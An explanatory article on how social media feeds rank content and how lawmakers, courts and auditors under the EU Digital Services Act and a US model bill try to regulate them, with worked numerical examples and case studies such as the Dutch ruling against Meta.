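# Combining technical, legal and social-science expertise in the regulation of recommender systems

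## How feeds rank content, and the gap between engineers and policy-makers

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually without a search query. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). By then they needed it because users were missing much of what was in their feeds. Instagram has reported that its users missed 70% of their feeds in 2016, before it began ranking posts. Recommender systems now order the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and they select songs, films and products on services outside social media.

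Governments have started to regulate recommender systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, and members of the US Congress have also introduced bills. Drafting such rules takes some knowledge of how the software works, what a law can require, and how feeds affect the people who read them, and hardly anyone has all three.

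*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists "interdisciplinary policy-making" as the last of eight open problems. Its 21 authors came from universities, civil society and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. They write that engineers and policy-makers each hold an enormous amount of specialised knowledge that the other group lacks. The two groups also use different words for the same problems. The DSA's drafters, for instance, wanted platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of systems that have hundreds of interacting components. The paper adds, without giving an example, that the disciplines probably differ in values and politics, which is awkward when the rules affect privacy and freedom of expression.

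### How a feed ranks posts

Narayanan complains that people treat feed algorithms as black boxes, even though the companies' engineers openly discuss the main design at conferences. The outline of that design varies much less between platforms than the details do. Stray and colleagues give a simplified version of the outline, drawing on the practitioners among them.

Ranking starts from a pool of items that can run to billions. Moderators and automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast search then gathers candidates for one user, usually a few hundred to a few thousand posts. This search can be rough because the ordering comes later. X gathers candidates both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, and also filters these posts, according to the description it published with its code.

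Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. Companies call this behaviour engagement and track it because they think it correlates with value to the user or to the business. The models in effect base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts, and they have a lot of data. By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are weak for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

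A formula, the value model, combines the predictions into one score. Each predicted response has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts. The system multiplies each probability *p* by its weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The models produce the probabilities, which differ for every user and post. People choose the weights, though engineers sometimes use software to search for good values. Many platforms add other signals, such as the credibility of a source, and Facebook has adjusted the total for how close the user is to the person posting.

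When a recommender system scores posts one at a time, all the posts from an account the user likes will score highly, and a feed in strict order of score could contain little else. Comparing every possible feed instead is infeasible, because a hundred posts can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders. Many systems therefore add a final step that compares the highest-scoring posts with one another and spreads out the authors and topics.

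### An invented example

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. Post A is a provocative opinion, and post B is a clear explanation of a new tax rule. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a reply | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Score from likes and replies** | | **0.60** | **0.30** |
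| Probability that the user would call it "worth my time" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Score with all three** | | **0.80** | **0.90** |

On likes and replies alone, A scores twice as high as B, even though the user is twice as likely to like B. Adding "worth my time" to the score with a weight of 1 puts B ahead, as would any weight above 0.75. A designer could also put B first without any survey, by cutting the weight on replies below 2.5. Neither change alters the predictions about likes or replies.

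Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, as in the "worth my time" row, and YouTube also runs satisfaction surveys. Companies can survey only a tiny share of users, so they train a model on the answers and use it to predict how everyone else would have answered. Stray and colleagues think this is a promising way to bring in what people value on reflection, provided that someone keeps checking the predictions against new survey answers.

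An engineer would probably start by checking the predictions, for example whether about five users in a hundred reply when the model puts the chance of a reply at 0.05. A lawyer would ask what went into the predictions and who is responsible for the result. Estimating someone's interests from past clicks may count as profiling, which is EU data-protection law's term for the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. A social scientist would distrust the survey answers, because people shade them towards what sounds respectable and the wording of a question can shift the result. Behavioural data can also mislead. If older users read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

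All these checks could pass even if most of the replies to post A were insults. The weight of 10 depends on a belief about what a reply means, and no one in particular is responsible for testing that belief.

### Managing risks or designing for values

A law can make a company look for harm in a system it already runs, or make it consider certain values while it designs the system. Stray and colleagues class the DSA as risk management. The draft they read required platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess every year whether their services spread illegal content, damaged fundamental rights or allowed manipulation affecting matters such as health, minors and elections. Platforms then had to reduce these risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. Stray and colleagues consider this approach narrow because it addresses only harms and mostly takes effect after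 engineers have built the system. Rules on "privacy by design" apply earlier, and a German law goes beyond harm by requiring platforms to meet certain standards for diversity of content.

Their case for starting from values is partly technical, because ranking software needs an objective. A rule against false news does not help a news service choose among true stories, and a rule against optimising for engagement leaves open what to optimise for instead. In the invented example, a risk assessor would ask whether ranking A first causes harm, while a designer starting from values would have to decide what the ranking is for.

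Making a feed serve a social goal takes more than changing a weight in its ranking formula. Stray and colleagues walk through the case of a news service that wants to show more politically diverse articles. Its staff first study whether exposure to opposing views backfires. They then have people rate sets of articles for constructive disagreement, train a model on the ratings, and build it into the ranking. They test the new ranking on past data and then on small groups of users. If engagement drops, they have to argue with colleagues over whether the added diversity justifies the loss. After launch, they set a limit on how far later changes may reduce diversity. They also keep checking whether readers become more tolerant, which is the purpose of the more varied feed.

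Facebook's experience shows the risk of relying too much on the design stage. In 2018 the company introduced a value model called "meaningful social interactions", whose stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The model weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too, because divisive posts attract comments, but he cannot confirm it because the internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked mostly stop at that point. Facebook had designed for a value and still needed people to look for harm afterwards, so the two approaches are less distinct than they first appear.

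Another episode comes close to the clash of values that Stray and colleagues suspected. Facebook surveyed users on which posts were good or bad "for the world" and, in early 2021, trained models on the answers. The first model that worked suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker one. Narayanan finds it striking that even here the engineers had no theory of what is good for the world and left that judgment to users. He attributes this to a wish to stay neutral between kinds of content and a belief that data are the best guide. Regulators who expect someone at the company to have a view of what a good feed looks like may be mistaken.

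Legislators have their own reasons to focus on harms, which are easier to name in a statute than the purpose of a feed. No single set of metrics suits both a music service and a news app, and even with a good metric, someone must decide what level is acceptable.

### What outsiders learn from published code

Stray and colleagues expected little from publishing the source code. Production code is extremely large and hard for outsiders to follow, and it may not mean much without the posts and user data it runs on. Privacy concerns make that data hard to share, and even aggregate figures can let someone re-identify individuals.

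Twitter released part of the code behind its feed on 31 March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged the code authentic but "highly redacted". Narayanan described what was missing in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter did not release the trained models or their data, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why a certain tweet had reached a certain user. It also withheld most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking, which platforms increasingly use to push borderline posts down the feed without telling anyone. Narayanan considered the table of weights the most useful disclosure. Twitter had to publish it separately because it adjusts the weights so often that it stores them outside the code.

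Even a plain number in the code can be misread. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but this doesn't mean their audience grew by the same factor, because a score only determines a post's place in the queue. In the invented example, doubling post A's final score from 0.80 to 1.60 moves it up exactly one place. In a feed of closely matched posts, the same doubling might move it past fifty others, and the extra readers would then generate further engagement. Measuring the actual effect requires an experiment that only the company can run.

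X published a new version in January 2026, and its owner Elon Musk presented it as a victory for transparency. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers disagreed and did not think the release would help anyone trying to understand how X works. The system now predicts engagement with a model based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the Grok-based version less transparent than it looks. He says earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. Any such bias would now be in the trained model, where someone reading the code cannot see it.

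X went further in August 2026, releasing a codebase 10 to 15 times larger. X's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, in an interview reposted by Slashdot, that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker. This meets part of the 2023 complaint. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can also check whether X has restricted their own posts. But outsiders who run the ranker still lack real users' private histories, and a feed's effects depend on how millions of people react to it and to each other.

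Stray and colleagues discuss a more modest kind of disclosure, a change log in which a company records the aim of each change, the evidence for it and what it altered. In 2020, Facebook might have recorded that it lowered the weight on reshares to 1.5 to reduce harmful content, because viral posts contain more of it. A regulator could learn more from an entry like this than from most of a codebase. The public knows these details only because an employee leaked the documents.

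### Bringing the professions together

Stray and colleagues briefly suggest closing the gap through training for both policy-makers and engineers, a strong commitment to evidence-based policy, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies and regulators try things out under controlled conditions. They also point to TechCongress, which recruits technologists and places them in congressional offices in Washington to inform technology legislation. They offer no evidence on how well any of these measures work.

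A technologist in a legislator's office who knows what a value model is can object to wording while the staff are still drafting it. But much of what legislators need to know is how feeds affect people, which engineering knowledge alone does not show. A sandbox could produce some of that evidence. Neither the technologist nor the sandbox would settle a disagreement about which values a feed should serve.

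The paper has a better example for that problem, from a much smaller system. Researchers building a recommender to match surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks had representatives of the affected groups help define the ranking function, including its weights. Whether this could work on a platform with a billion users is an open question, and the paper describes such methods as "not well developed".

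*A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, by the computer scientist Edelson and her co-authors, addresses the language problem by comparing feeds to vehicles that manufacturers build for different purposes. Edelson hopes the paper has made public discussion of feeds more useful. Stray has since tried showing people how feeds work. In September 2026 he and Renée DiResta, of Georgetown University's public policy school, introduced MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see how their own feed works and change it (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). A legislator might learn more about weights from ten minutes with such a tool than from a briefing. Ordinary users may be harder to win over, since most recommender controls never attract more than a few percent of them, according to the 2022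 paper.

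## Writing legal terms that match how ranking works

Legislators who want to regulate a feed must describe part of the ranking process in terms that platform lawyers, auditors and judges can apply. Stray and colleagues compared three such terms with how recommender systems work and found problems with all of them. Two of the terms, "main parameters" and "not based on profiling", came from Article 29 of the draft DSA and are now law in Articles 27 and 38. The third, "amplification", appears in several other proposed laws.

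### "Main parameters"

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria for choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. To an engineer, "parameters" usually means the learned numbers inside a neural network, and there can be billions of them. Stray and colleagues assumed that the drafters did not mean those. The term could still refer to the data used to make predictions, the predictions themselves or the weights in the value model. In the earlier invented example, a platform could tell users that it looks at their past activity, that it predicts whether they will reply, or that it counts a reply ten times as much as a like, but only the last explains why the provocative post came first.

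The platforms have had to define the phrase themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, a commentary from a Georgetown University centre that connects research with technology policy, tabulates the definitions they gave auditors in the first round of DSA audits. The table also covers a second phrase from Article 27, about how users reach the setting for changing their feed.

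| | "Main parameters" | "Directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals that inform recommender systems" | Reachable from the main part of the feed or by an intuitive click; TikTok redacted its definition of "easily accessible" |
| Pinterest | The most significant criteria, in the words of the law | A pop-up at first, then two clicks through the settings |
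| Snap | "Primary factors determining output" | Visible, and available to all users |

TikTok's categories are information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. Almost any large recommender system uses all three, so a description at that level would also fit YouTube. Snap's definition does address what determines the output, but it leaves "factor" undefined. Google and X gave their auditors no definitions.

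TikTok's choice also affected its related duty to tell users how they can influence the main parameters. The company decided that content filters, language settings and non-personalised feeds did not count as ways to do this.

Vague wording survives changes in technology. A regulator could keep that advantage and still be specific by leaving the wording as it is and publishing an interpretation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for EU policymakers, proposes reading "main parameters" as the specific input data and weights. Outsiders could then compare one platform with another, or with itself a year earlier.

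### "Not based on profiling"

Under Article 38, very large online platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. The obvious candidate, a feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, might not qualify, because the software has to look up whom the user follows. That list is personal data and reveals much about the user's interests, and EU data-protection law mentions interests in its definition of profiling. Stray and colleagues therefore warned that the rule might exclude even Twitter's old chronological timeline.

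A decent counter-argument is that profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, and software that fetches posts from a list of accounts does not evaluate anyone. TikTok nevertheless listed its Following feed among the systems based on profiling, possibly because of how it ranks that feed.

A factsheet from the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025), advises that the alternative feed should not track people's behaviour or personal data. Read literally, this would rule out a list of followed accounts. The factsheet also says that while the alternative is switched on, the platform should stop collecting data for later profiling. In response to the board's draft guidelines, Meta objected that neither the DSA nor data-protection law contains such a ban. Article 38 does concern what a feed is based on, and a company could collect data without using them in that feed.

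Stray and colleagues suggested different wording that would require platforms to offer a feed personalised only by explicit user controls, not by implicit signals such as clicks and watch time. An engineer could check a system against that rule, which would presumably allow personalisation based on the accounts a user follows. The Knight-Georgetown Institute moves further from the chronological model and suggests ranking the non-profiled feed by what users value on average, because purely chronological feeds favour accounts that post constantly.

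### The Dutch ruling against Meta

The first court ruling on these articles depended on a simpler matter, whether an app keeps a user's choice. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam in September 2025. The published extract of its summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes the chronological feeds that Meta had offered since 2022. Facebook users had to find theirs in a separate settings menu. Instagram's Android app did not show that another feed existed. Users who switched were returned to the profiled feed when they reopened the app, and they had to go back to it even to read direct messages.

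On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in its case against Meta. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that users who deliberately choose the non-profiled feed do not reverse that choice merely by opening another part of the app, and that making them choose again at every visit wears them down. It found that resetting the choice was incompatible with Article 27, which lets users select their preferred option, and with the ban on manipulative design in Article 25. It ordered Meta to keep the user's choice and make the non-profiled feeds easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance.

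The case did not address what profiling means. Bits of Freedom itself described the chronological feed as free of profiling, and the order refers to "a chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based recommendation system". The judge could see that the app did not keep a user's setting without knowing how it ranked posts, which probably made this duty much easier to enforce than the duty to explain main parameters.

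Technical knowledge mattered more when the courts had to set a deadline. Bits of Freedom said Meta could comply in two weeks because it only needed to change its interface and settings. Meta said it needed six to twelve months. When it later asked the appeal court for a delay, it promised to finish by 31 January 2026, citing privacy and security checks, testing, and approval by Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that a quick temporary fix carried greater risks and gave Meta until 31 December 2025. Meta made the changes for about 96% of users on 6 January 2026, roughly three months after the ruling, which was much longer than Bits of Freedom had estimated and much shorter than Meta had first said.

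The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA, but said it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. The court also had to decide whether Instagram users would understand that a small "v" beside "For you" opens a menu. It found this plausible because the symbol is common. The judgment cites no user tests, although a researcher could have asked a few hundred people.

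Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judge had interpreted existing EU rules rather than created a stricter national one. According to Fabbri, the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the duty by July 2026.

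Even a duty this visible took months to check. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes repeated tests of the apps. Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different users different designs, so the testers often could not tell an experiment from a bug or a breach. By August 2026, they concluded that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders.

### "Amplification"

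Users share a post, the recommender system shows it to more people, and some of them share it again. The word "amplification" implies a separation between what people post and what the algorithm does with it, but in this loop each affects the other.

Many definitions of amplification leave out a baseline for comparison. Stray and colleagues quote one from research on extremism, which describes amplification as promoting extreme content at the expense of more moderate views. A feed has a limited number of places, so every post in it displaces another. Something moderate is practically always available, so under this definition a platform amplifies nearly every extreme post it shows.

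Other definitions divide a type of content's share of users' feeds by its share of everything available. Here is an invented example.

| | Items of this type | All items | Share of items | Share of feeds | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Spammers add 50 items of this type | 100 | 1,050 | 9.5% | 12% | 1.26 |
| Instead, the platform deletes 25 items | 25 | 975 | 2.6% | 8% | 3.1 |

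After the spam arrives, users see a fifth more of the material, yet measured amplification falls by more than a third. The platform would have broken a legal limit of 1.5 before the spam but not afterwards. If the platform instead deletes half the original items, users see less of the material, but measured amplification rises because the pool shrinks faster than exposure. A platform that moderates well could therefore score worse on this measure than one that doesn't moderate at all.

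A chronological feed is another baseline for measuring amplification. It makes sense for Twitter, which began with a newest-first timeline, and several studies have compared Twitter's chronological and ranked feeds. But Netflix, Spotify and Amazon have no natural chronological version, and a list of every YouTube video in order of upload would be useless. Even on Twitter the baseline isn't neutral, because an account that posts fifty times a day fills more of a chronological feed than one that posts once. Stray and colleagues conclude that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems.

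European courts have recently turned to a different test, whether the operator controls how content spreads. Hosting services have legal protection that spares them from liability for everything their users post. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2026 that a service can lose this protection if it uses an algorithm to control dissemination, according to *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026). In September a Frankfurt court held Meta liable for scam advertisements because Meta's algorithms ruled out the hosting defence, according to *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stan, 2026). A test of control needs no baseline, but any company that chooses its own weights has some control. Judges will therefore have to decide how much is too much, and they need to understand the feeds in each case to do so. A German court named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that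 could keep their protection. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) says that the court got Bluesky's feeds wrong, but finds its reasoning about user control promising.

### The Better Feeds model bill

Before drafting any legal text, the Knight-Georgetown Institute formed a working group of researchers who study the design of recommender systems and experts from industry and policy. The group's report, *Better Feeds*, appeared in March 2025, and a model bill for legislators to adapt followed in November. The group argues that a feed can stay personalised while aiming at something better than short-term engagement, so the choice is not limited to today's feeds and chronological ones.

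The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* would require platforms to list their recommender systems, describe each input and its source, and disclose the weights. It avoids the terms "main parameters" and "amplification", and defines weights as numeric settings that apply across the whole user base, such as the contribution of each factor to an item's ranking. This definition covers the value model but not the billions of numbers learned in training.

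The working group wanted platforms to publish every weight, but the bill only requires them to sort the weights into quartiles by importance. This can hide differences that change the ranking. In the example of the two posts, if only likes and replies count, the provocative post comes first when a reply is weighted ten times as much as a like, but second when it is weighted twice as much. The disclosure could look identical in both cases because replies have the largest weight in each. "Importance" is also ambiguous, since a large weight on something users rarely do may affect the ranking less than a small weight on something they do often. The bill requires the state's attorney general to clarify the disclosures in later rules.

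Platforms would also have to publish each year the objectives and metrics they use to judge the teams that design their feeds. The reason appears in a footnote to an earlier set of draft clauses, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*. Companies track hundreds or thousands of metrics, and a full list would not show which ones take priority when they conflict. The metrics used to judge teams are a better guide to those priorities. This clause, which few lawyers would have thought of, seems to owe most to people who have worked inside a platform.

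The bill's boldest clause would require any recommender system that uses personal data to maximise, by default, at least one measure of "long-term user value". The bill defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Likes, clicks and watch time do not count as evidence of it, but settings, survey answers and predictions of survey answers do, so the "worth my time" prediction in the earlier example would qualify. Because the bill lets each platform choose its own measure, an outside check matters. *Long-Term User Value* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) adds that outside surveys of regret can show whether the chosen measure is any good.

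The bill's drafting still has a gap similar to the problem with profiling. The institute's explanation treats the list of accounts a user follows as a possible sign of long-term preference. But the bill defines engagement as any interaction with an item and counts accounts as items, so on a literal reading, following an account counts only as engagement.

### Holdout experiments

Platforms run thousands of short experiments a year and reward product teams for quick gains in usage. A change that raises clicks this month may leave people less satisfied next year. To detect this, a company can keep some users on the old version and compare them with everyone else later. Many platforms already keep such holdout groups. The bill would require them to run each comparison for at least 12 months, publish the average results on their measures of long-term value, and pay for a yearly independent audit.

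Suppose, as an invented example, that after a year 61% of surveyed users in the holdout group call their time on the platform well spent, against 58% of the users who received the changes. With 2,000 answers from each group, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one survey to the next, is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 2,000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0155

The gap of 0.03 is then about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of about two, so the company could report no significant difference. With 20,000 answers per group, the same gap is about 6 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. If one in fifty invited users replies, the larger survey requires inviting a million people per group. A small platform might not have that many users, and a large one might be reluctant to invite them.

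The bill sets no minimum size for holdout groups and does not require platforms to assign users to them at random. It leaves the design of the groups to rules that the attorney general must write. Those rules would also have to account for users who quit during the year, because the most dissatisfied people may have left before they can answer questions. A single holdout group can show only the combined effect of a year's changes, not which change caused harm.

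Withholding a change for a year would be hard to defend if it protects users, so the attorney general could exempt changes that reduce direct and immediate harm, provided they do not increase engagement or revenue. A safety fix that also brought people back to the app would not qualify.

### What users want and what the public needs

A feed could do well on all these measures and still be bad for an election. If millions of people decide, on careful reflection, to read news from only one political side, each may be content with the feed while voters lose the common facts they need to argue with one another. Stray and colleagues argue more generally that a system devoted only to individual well-being can leave society worse off. A holdout experiment would probably miss this damage, because both groups live with the result of the same election. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell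 your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a rival policy guide that calls for "societal value" alongside user value.

The drafters have a good reason to limit their rule to individual users. A platform can find out what its users want by asking them, but a state that defined a healthy political feed would be deciding what citizens ought to read. Other rules can deal with public harms. The working group also wants platforms to measure and publish the harm their recommender systems do to at-risk groups, and the EU's DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections.

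This answer works better in Europe than in the United States. The model bill omits the working group's proposal on measuring harm, so a state that passed the bill alone would have no provision for elections. The bill does give platforms some freedom to consider public goals, because a user's aspirations can include them. Facebook asked users roughly about such goals when it surveyed them on which posts were "good for the world". A company could probably count predictions of the answers as evidence of long-term user value, but the bill would not require any company to run such a survey.

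## Checking compliance under the EU Digital Services Act

The DSA goes further than the model bill on public harms. It requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to look for harm to society as well as to their own users. Checking that a platform has done this properly is much harder than checking that an app saves a setting.

### The yearly cycle

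Article 34 requires platforms to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or minors, at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover how the design of the recommender system influences these risks. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 37 requires the platform to hire and pay an independent auditor every year, and Article 42 requires it to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the auditor, except for confidential parts. The public gets these documents late; the first audits covered August 2023 to June 2024 and came out at the end of 2024.

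Researchers can get data from platforms directly instead of relying on the reports. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks, and obliges platforms to give researchers access to data that is already public. With logs of what real users saw, researchers could answer questions that they cannot answer with outside tests. But even access to public data has caused disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached its duty to provide this access, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). X had to draw up a plan for researchers' access after the Commission fined it €120 million that December, according to Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026).

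The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Its technical unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, opened in Seville in 2023. The centre's data scientists, social scientists and legal experts study platforms' risk assessments, test how their algorithms behave and support investigations. The centre is probably the closest EU equivalent to the mixed teams that Stray and colleagues had in mind. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes to any one case, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret.

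### What the auditors did

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the auditors mostly checked procedures when assessing compliance with Articles 34 and 35. They checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a measure, and had paperwork that met the law's formal requirements, all of which an auditor can confirm without using the platform. The recommendations also concerned paperwork. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search suggested clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

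Most opinions on the risk duties were positive, some of them with comments, and only X received negative ones. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how the company had assessed the influence of its recommender system, among other things. Under X's policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", borderline posts stay up but reach fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI objected that it should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

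Four other platforms, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received disclaimers, which means that the auditor declined to give an overall opinion on their risk duties. The Commission was investigating all four at the time and has since pursued them. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong had advised its members to withhold an opinion in such cases, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared being contradicted later.

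X did not carry out FTI's recommendations. For the second year's audit, it hired BDO, another member of the industry group, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules require companies to do it periodically so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. Still, a platform that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has little reason to fear an audit. Rotating auditors on a schedule the platform doesn't control, or having the state pay them, would reduce the problem.

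### Financial auditing applied to feeds

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a paper by legal scholars and computer scientists, compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed an assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched staff carry out procedures and repeated some procedures themselves.

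These methods suit financial accounts. If a company's software blocks payments without a second signature today, it will do so tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommender system, however, retrains on new data and responds to each user's clicks, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it will behave the following month. The company may also be showing different versions to different people.

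The auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. This is how they checked the choice of feed under Article 27:

| Platform and auditor | Check |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that users could find and change the option |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Tried to establish whether the options worked throughout the period, and reported too little evidence to tell |

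EY's check of YouTube came closest to testing the feed itself, but EY did not report how large the difference was. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms did well on checks with similar limits. This gives auditors a reason not to admit the limits of their evidence.

The Dutch case against Meta is a rough test of these audits. EY had found the choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible", but the Amsterdam court later ordered Meta to make that choice easier to reach. Meta may have changed its apps in between, and the law does not define that phrase. But an auditor who closed and reopened the app could have checked within minutes whether it kept the user's choice of feed.

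Auditors who rely on what a platform tells them also risk being misled. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34% of the videos came with the explanation that the user had commented on similar ones. The comparison covers only the public versions of the audits, so the confidential versions may describe deeper technical work.

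### A behavioural audit, step by step

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural audits, which feed a recommender simulated or real user behaviour and measure what it returns. Their example is the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

The auditors first choose a question, in this case whether minors see fewer personalised advertisements than adults. They create two groups of automated accounts, one with stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other of 18 to 25. Both groups have the same mix of genders, EU countries and interests such as gaming, beauty and fitness. Each account searches for and watches videos about its interest, so that the platform has a history to use for personalisation. For the next 20 days, it uses the app for up to an hour a day while software records every advertisement. Finally, the auditors count how many advertisements match each account's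 interest and compare the groups.

Most of this would work equally well for a feed. To test a "not interested" button, auditors could play the same videos on two sets of accounts, press the button on only one set, and count how many similar videos appear in each set's feeds over the following weeks.

The last step of the proposal needs more work. Auditors would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, so a smaller audit would be more likely to find against the platform. Suppose that 28 of 100 advertisements shown to adults match their interests, against 20 of 100 for minors. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant, so the platform would fail. With 1,000 advertisements per group and the same percentages, the gap is about 4.2 standard errors and the platform would pass. It would be better to compare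 minors with different interests. If minors' gaming accounts are shown more gaming advertisements than minors' beauty accounts, advertisements are being matched to interests, although the match might be based on the video on screen rather than a profile of the user.

The authors also acknowledge that auditors need separate software for every platform, and that researchers invent the scenarios by intuition, so the simulated accounts cover a small part of what people do and behave unlike real users. Other researchers have struggled to replicate such audits. Even with better software, simulated accounts could show that a feed served forty sad videos in an hour, but not whether watching them makes people depressed. Auditors also can't see which part of the system picked the videos, so they may detect a pattern without learning its cause.

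The Commission's audit rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave the rest to professional judgment. Solarova and colleagues want methods standardised enough to compare platforms, but warn that rigid ones would not fit different services or keep up with changes in the algorithms. Counting sad videos, for instance, would not help to audit a shopping site. A platform that knows the exact test in advance can also tune its feed to pass. One sensible compromise would be to leave the scenarios open and standardise what auditors must disclose, such as the number of accounts, their stated ages and the length of each session, since these choices can change the result.

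### TikTok and addictive design

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced two sets of preliminary findings on the feed in 2026. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence as TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, the scientific literature, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The Commission cites research suggesting that a constant supply of new content can lead to compulsive behaviour. It also accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of such behaviour, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people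 open it, and considers the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. This figure alone can't show whether TikTok's design causes such heavy use. According to the transcript, he also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children, which cannot be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

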